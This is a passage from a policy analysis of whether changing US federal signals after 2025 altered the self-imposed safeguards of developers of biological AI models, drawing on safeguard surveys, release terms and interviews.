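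The European Union uses a lower threshold, but its rules would also ordinarily exclude a large model that produces only protein or DNA sequences. In its 2025 guidelines on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the European Commission set an indicative threshold of 10²³ operations, the same figure as in the revoked American trigger, but applied it to models that can generate language, images or video. A developer who combined a sequence model with a chatbot might bring it within the rules.

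European policy on biology seems to be following the American preference for controlling DNA. The European Commission has put synthesis screening into a biotechnology bill, according to ARI (2026), and Hopkins describes similar efforts in the United Kingdom and New Zealand. She expects screening to spread further because foreign suppliers will have to meet American standards to sell to federally funded laboratories. Foreign rules would thus have given a developer little more reason to keep its safeguards than American rules did, unless its model was also a general-purpose one.

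### Reasonable expectations in December 2026

A university laboratory that builds biological models could expect more paperwork in 2027, mostly about its experiments. By mid-January, its institution must set up a committee to review potentially dangerous research, appoint an official contact and arrange annual training. The procurement deadlines follow, and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, advises them to work out the effects beforehand. The laboratory may still choose its own training data and publish its weights, as long as it avoids listed partners abroad and its funder's guidance adds no conditions.

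A company without federal funding had no new duty to prepare for. It could expect more DNA suppliers to ask who it was and what it was making, since many would find it easier to treat all customers alike. A screening law within a few years was also a real possibility. Neither change would affect how the company trained or released a model.

A federal rule on the models themselves looked unlikely before the next president takes office in January 2029. The administration had just exempted computational work in writing, the leading bills regulated DNA, and even supporters of stricter biosecurity had focused their requests on suppliers. However, the Congressional Research Service reports that NIST is also looking for ways to reduce the risks of AI design tools as part of its work on DNA screening, described in NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*. That work might produce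 advice for developers, but NIST cannot require them to follow it.

The exemption is still only executive policy, so officials could withdraw it much faster than Congress could repeal a law. A serious attack, or tests showing that screening misses dangerous designs, would give them a reason to do so.

Evo 2 probably took less than a year from the choice of its data to its release. A developer who began a similar project in December 2026 could expect to finish it well before a new administration could write any rules, so the prospect of federal regulation gave the developer little reason to exclude data or build a system for vetting users. Keeping a record of the training data and any safety tests would still have been worthwhile, because it takes little work and almost any later rule would require it.

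## Whether developers limited themselves less after the signals changed

By February 2025 the developers of biological models had little reason to expect a federal rule, and in July 2026 the government put in writing that most computational work was exempt. If the prospect of a rule had been restraining developers, new limits on their models should have become less common after these changes. Surveys, release terms and interviews show no clear decline, but so few developers had limited their models before that a decline would be hard to detect.

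### Counts of safeguards

In Epoch AI's first count of safeguards, published in 2025, Villalobos and Atanasov found them on fewer than 3 per cent of more than 360 biological models. They counted data filtering, risk evaluations, refusals and access controls, and found more of these on the most capable models. In its second count, of 1,196 models released since about September 2024, Epoch AI found documented safeguards on 3.2 per cent.

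The second count includes general chatbots such as GPT-5.2. Epoch AI found safeguards on 95 per cent of these frontier language models and 1.4 per cent of the other models. Its percentages are consistent with 38 models having safeguards, made up of 21 frontier language models and 17 others. Of those 17, about 11 had extra safety training after their main training, 6 were trained on data that excluded dangerous sequences, and 1 had filters on requests or outputs (at least one model combined two methods). Evo 2 and ESM3-open are two of the roughly six models in the survey whose training data excluded dangerous sequences.

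The fall in the share of models with safeguards, from almost 3 per cent to 1.4 per cent, is weak evidence that developers relaxed, because Epoch AI chose the models differently each time. For the first count, it favoured recent models that stood out for capability, size or scientific impact. For the second, it searched about 34,000 papers and included many obscure tools. The 72 models it labelled "notable" are more like those in the first count, and 35 per cent of them had safeguards. If all the frontier language models were among the 72, about 4 of the other 50 had safeguards, or 8 per cent. That share is higher than in the first count, but it is based on only about four models with safeguards.

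The second count may also be too low. Epoch AI used a language model to extract most of its data from papers. Its staff checked every safeguard the model identified, but not every paper where it identified none. Developers may also have safeguards they never described in a paper.

Epoch AI has not published a breakdown of the results by release date, and shares the details of safeguards only on request. Even that breakdown might not reveal a change. Suppose half the models without a chatbot's safeguards came out before January 2025 and half after, and the earlier half had 11 of the 17 safeguards and the later half had 6. Safeguards would seem to have fallen by nearly half, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in three.

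RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, studied how dangerous the leading tools were and how easily people could obtain them. According to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), the team found 1,131 tools: 890 through the scientific literature, 196 from experts' suggestions and 45 through targeted searches. It shortlisted 367 and assessed 57 in eight categories, from protein engineering to predicting the properties of pathogens. Each tool's score combined its potential for misuse with its maturity and availability.

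According to RAND, the team recommended action on 13 of the 57 tools and case-by-case follow-up on another 15. Chan and colleagues report that 8 of the 13 most worrying tools were fully open source, and that the team found no correlation between a tool's capacity for misuse and how accessible it was. If developers had been restricting tools in proportion to the danger, the riskiest ones should have been harder to get.

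The Index does not show a change over time. Its comparison of release years ends in 2024, so it mostly describes choices developers made before Trump revoked the Biden order. Their restraint was already unrelated to risk. RAND is developing a continuously updated successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which could eventually show a trend.

### Major releases from 2023 to 2026

The terms of individual releases give more detail than the surveys. The compute figures for RFdiffusion and AlphaFold 3 come from Rivera. Most of the information on releases after mid-2025 comes from Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a review for NTI based partly on expert interviews.

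| Release | Builder | Training compute as a multiple of 10²³ | Self-imposed limit | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion, 2023 | University | 0.002 | None reported | – |
| AlphaMissense, September 2023 | Large technology firm | Unclear | Weights withheld | Preventing unsafe uses |
| Evo, February 2024 | Non-profit and universities | 0.13 | Data exclusion | Reducing misuse |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Large technology firm | 1.4 | Server only, then weights for academics | Terms reserve it for non-commercial use |
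| ESM3, mid-2024 | Start-up | 11 (largest version) | Small version filtered and open, largest version hosted | Reducing misuse, for the filter |
| Evo 2, February 2025 | Non-profit with company and university partners | 22 | Data exclusion | Reducing misuse |
| Boltz-2, 2025 | University-led team | Unclear | None reported | – |
| RFdiffusion3, December 2025 | University | Unclear | None reported | – |
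| IsoDDE, early 2026 | Drug-discovery company | Unclear | Closed to outsiders | Proprietary data and methods |
| Nabla's latest models, by spring 2026 | Start-up | Unclear | Closed to outsiders | None reported |
| GPT-Rosalind, April 2026 | General AI company | Probably well above 1, but not mainly trained on sequences | Trusted-access programme | None reported |

Different organisations built different kinds of tool in the two periods, so it is fairer to compare each organisation's later releases with its own earlier ones. The University of Washington released RFdiffusion openly in 2023 and did the same with RFdiffusion3 in December 2025. The new version is about ten times faster and combines abilities that previously required several models. The university had placed no limit on the original, so it had none to relax when the federal threat ended.

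The Arc Institute excluded the same kind of viruses from both Evo models, but it chose Evo 2's data before the revocation. Google DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs became more restrictive after the revocation. Academics can download AlphaFold 3's weights, but Isomorphic gives outsiders no access to IsoDDE, its newer drug-design system. Teran reports that the company attributes much of IsoDDE's improvement to proprietary data and methods, which it would probably not want to share with competitors.

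GPT-Rosalind is a language model for biology and drug discovery that can use more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. OpenAI offers it only through a trusted-access programme, whose first partners include Amgen and Moderna. Vetting users makes misuse harder, but a company would also have a commercial reason to launch an expensive product with large pharmaceutical customers.

EvolutionaryScale would have been the most useful company to follow, but the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a philanthropic research institute, has since acquired it. The institute's choices about a successor to ESM3 will not show what an independent start-up would have done without the prospect of a federal rule.

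None of these builders is reported to have dropped a security limit after January 2025. This is only weak evidence that restraint held steady, because few of them had such a limit and releases lag well behind decisions. If a project takes about a year from choosing data to publication, only models released from early 2026 onwards are likely to reflect data choices made after the revocation. Most of the 2026 models in the table are closed commercial products. RFdiffusion3 is a better test of whether the revocation affected decisions to publish weights, since a developer can change that decision until release, but its builder had favoured open release all along.

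### How developers explain their choices

Rivera wrote his 2025 study for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an American research organisation, after ten informal interviews. He reports that academics publish their models because their field values openness and they want others to use their work. Most also cannot afford to host a model themselves. These reasons applied just as much when the Biden order was in force.

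Not all ten interviewees were developers. The ten included Sarah Carter, Samuel Curtis and Bryce Johnson, who worked on the two other main studies of developers' views, so the three studies are less independent than they appear.

Carter and Butchello first conducted six interviews with developers and funders who had adopted or considered managed access. They later interviewed 15 people about their proposed framework. This was a sensible way to learn how managed access works, but it left out developers who had never thought about restricting a model. They noted that developers had few resources to help them decide which tools were risky and what to do about them.

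*Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations* (Curtis, Johnson and colleagues, 2024), the protein designers' reply to the AI Safety Institute, includes a short survey of their field. Between 48 and 54 people answered each question. About three-quarters of the responses came from a conference in Denmark in November 2024, so most respondents were European and had less reason than Americans to care about US rules.

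About half the respondents had seen at least one paper whose safety or security implications worried them. They disagreed widely on whether such worries sometimes justify limiting access to a tool. Most did not believe the security reasons developers had given for past limits. One disputed case was AlphaMissense, which predicts whether a change to a human protein is likely to be harmful. Google DeepMind withheld its weights to prevent "potentially unsafe applications", but some protein scientists doubted that this was the only reason.

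Because of this distrust, a company that withholds weights for security reasons may lose respect among protein designers, who suspect a commercial motive. The Arc Institute avoided most of that suspicion by leaving out viral genomes and publishing everything else. Developers who care about their reputation could therefore be more willing to exclude data but less willing to withhold weights.

Curtis and colleagues also told the institute that even non-binding guidance could affect research through "the incentives and precedents it creates", for example by influencing funding or later regulation. None of the three studies comes closer to saying that federal signals change developers' conduct. But Curtis and colleagues were trying to persuade officials to consult scientists, and they described what guidance might do without reporting any decision it had changed.

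None of the three studies reports asking developers whether the Biden order or its revocation changed their plans, so there is no direct evidence of motive. Developers have explained the limits in the table by citing misuse, commercial use or proprietary information, and none has mentioned an expected federal rule. A company might have considered such a rule but not said so, because saying so would make its concern about misuse look less sincere.

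### Safeguards developed after the revocation

Microsoft is the clearest example of an American company that adopted a new security limit after January 2025. Its researchers had tested whether people could use biological AI tools to disguise dangerous sequences from DNA suppliers' screening software. The team judged that some of its data and tools could help somebody evade screening. Carter and Butchello report that Microsoft therefore arranged tiered access with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Microsoft had no obvious commercial reason to restrict this material. But it was publishing the study in *Science*, and journals have become more interested in managed access, so the publisher may have influenced the decision.

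Google DeepMind has meanwhile developed SynthID Bio, which watermarks proteins designed by AI. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, published in September 2026, explains that an algorithm alters the choice of certain amino acids to create a hidden pattern without impairing the protein's function. A DNA supplier with the right key can detect the pattern and check that it matches the customer's description of the order. The watermark would help the supplier recognise orders that are probably safe, provided that only tools with good safeguards added it.

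SynthID Bio's watermark does not restrict what a model can design or who may use it, so it is an investment in safety but not a self-imposed limit. It is still a proof of concept, and attackers could avoid it by using an open model that adds no watermark. A missing watermark would reveal little about whether a design is legitimate, because many legitimate designs would not have one either. The watermark could benefit Google DeepMind commercially if it helped customers' orders pass screening faster.

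The project shows that a leading developer kept spending money on biosecurity when no federal rule on its models was likely. Federal policy may also have redirected that effort, since a developer had more reason to build tools that help suppliers once the government had decided to control DNA synthesis. But Curtis and colleagues had already suggested in December 2024 that developers of biological models could make significant technical contributions to screening, so the idea did not depend on Trump's policy.

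Researchers have also continued to propose restrictions on data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that more than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a 2025 conference marking 50 years since Asilomar. Their proposed Biosecurity Data Levels would leave most biological data unrestricted and control new data on dangerous traits before developers could obtain it. Researchers would analyse the most sensitive data on secure computers and could take away only checked results, not the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data. The restrictions would not apply to a pathogen causing a serious current outbreak.

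Bloomfield and colleagues argue that these controls would make it safer to release models openly, because fewer people would have the data needed to fine-tune them for harm. A developer would then have less need to limit its own model. The proposal relies on regulation because its supporters do not expect voluntary exclusion to be enough, so their support is weak evidence of how developers behave without regulation. In August 2026, RAND also recommended protecting biological tools and datasets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Developers thus remained under pressure from biosecurity specialists after federal pressure eased.

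### Support for rules on DNA suppliers

Developers have been much more willing to support rules for DNA suppliers than rules for their own models. The protein designers promised in March 2024 to buy from suppliers that screen orders, and the heads of several AI companies asked Congress in June 2026 to require screening. A sceptic could see this as an attempt to shift regulation onto another industry.

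The timing fits poorly with the explanation that protein designers promoted screening only to avoid a rule on models, because they would have had less reason to promote it once such a rule became unlikely. Their scientific argument has stayed the same, that a design cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes it. The AI companies that signed the June letter, by contrast, may have hoped that a law on DNA would satisfy some of their critics, since legislators were still discussing rules for general models in 2026.

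Protein designers, as customers, would also bear some of the cost of mandatory screening. But Curtis and colleagues also asked the government to fund grants and competitions for better screening tools, and their own field would be well placed to win them. They were open to some measures aimed at models, but wanted better tests first and outside funding for any academic group that had to control access.

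Support for screening therefore shows where developers would prefer the government to act, but not whether they became less careful with their models. The White House did not issue its binding screening policy until November 2026, so confidence in it could not have influenced any of the releases in the table.

### Other changes during the same period

Even a clear change in developers' limits after January 2025 would be hard to attribute to federal signals, because the technology was changing too. Teran reports that large biological models still struggle to predict the effects of viral mutations, and that specialised tools often outperform them. A developer might therefore reasonably decide that excluding viral data from a large model does little for security. The Frontier Model Forum warns that general AI systems may become able to reproduce some functions of restricted tools. If they do,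 withholding a specialised model will offer less protection than it did in 2024, regardless of federal policy.

The danger may also be moving towards general models that can explain and operate biological tools. Harvard's Belfer Center says the most immediate risk is that chatbots and open-source tools lower barriers. Safeguards in the chatbot would then make sense even if the underlying design tool stayed open. Some experts told Teran that efforts to connect language models to outside biological tools had paused, possibly because Anthropic and OpenAI had become more cautious.

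The mix of developers has also changed, which could raise the share of closed models even if no developer became more cautious. Anthropic has bought a biotechnology start-up, and companies with private data are building more of the leading tools. Federal funding cuts have left some university laboratories unable to start new projects. If companies kept 60 per cent of their models closed and universities kept 5 per cent closed, an increase in companies' share of new models from 10 to 30 per cent would raise the overall share of closed models from 10.5 to 21.5 per cent.

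Funding cuts could also reduce self-imposed limits directly. A laboratory that cannot pay staff to vet users may publish its model or abandon it. Federal policy would have caused that change by taking away money rather than by making a rule less likely.

Most of the world's biological design tools also come from countries where US policy signals are weaker. Zakaria reports that the RAND Europe team found tools from 76 countries, and that the 57 tools it assessed came from 24. Comparing American and foreign developers could help separate the effect of US policy from changes in technology, but Epoch AI has not published its safeguard figures by country.

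### Three possible explanations

The record contains little evidence that federal signals strongly influenced developers. If they had, new limits should have become rarer after early 2025, especially among American companies whose models used more than 10²³ operations in training, and developers should have dropped burdensome limits, such as managed access, first. But Microsoft added a limit, Isomorphic kept its new system closed, and the makers of general models kept testing for biological risks. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were all assessed for risk and tested for dangerous biological abilities before release.

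Makers of general models also have to consider state laws and European rules that mostly do not cover sequence models, so their behaviour tells us little about what a protein-design company would do. Very few American companies have publicly released a large sequence model that they planned entirely after January 2025. The evidence counts against the idea that federal signals had a large, general effect, but it cannot rule out that the Biden order encouraged EvolutionaryScale's filter, or that some company has since quietly dropped plans for a similar one.

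If professional norms and reputation mattered more than federal policy, each developer should have behaved much the same before and after Biden's order was revoked, as the University of Washington and the Arc Institute did. Google DeepMind also withheld AlphaMissense's weights, citing security, a month before Biden signed the order, so it did not need the order's reporting requirement to make that decision.

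However, norms are a suspiciously convenient explanation because they can explain both open releases and restrictions. The survey of protein designers allows a more precise prediction. If academics distrust security reasons for closing models, they should prefer to exclude data or support DNA screening. As predicted, no university or non-profit builder in the table withheld weights for security reasons, but the cost of hosting a model would produce the same result. Federal policy may also have strengthened the norms. Scientists who began to discuss misuse partly because officials were asking about it could have kept doing so after the officials lost interest.

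A third possibility is that the revocation did the most damage by ending work on common standards and tests. In that case, limits would remain rare and inconsistent, and even willing developers would not know what to measure. This fits the record well. Epoch AI's percentages imply that, outside the frontier language models, only about 12 of more than 1,100 models had a documented risk assessment and about 9 had been tested for risky abilities. According to the 2026 forum post *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, little published work measures what biological models could contribute to an attack. Few people have the skills to do it, and many of them are still in training or earn high salaries in industry.

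Tests were already scarce under Biden, so Trump's policy did not necessarily cause the current lack of them. By January 2025, the AI Safety Institute had only asked questions about biological models. Still, a good federal test could have helped developers that wanted to be careful but had no biosecurity specialist. NTI and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, have started a working group on evaluation, and RAND plans to offer developers a self-assessment calculator. If these efforts produce shared tests, the revocation may only have delayed them. Most university laboratories would still lack the money to manage access, so better tests would probably affect what data they leave out more than who can use their models.
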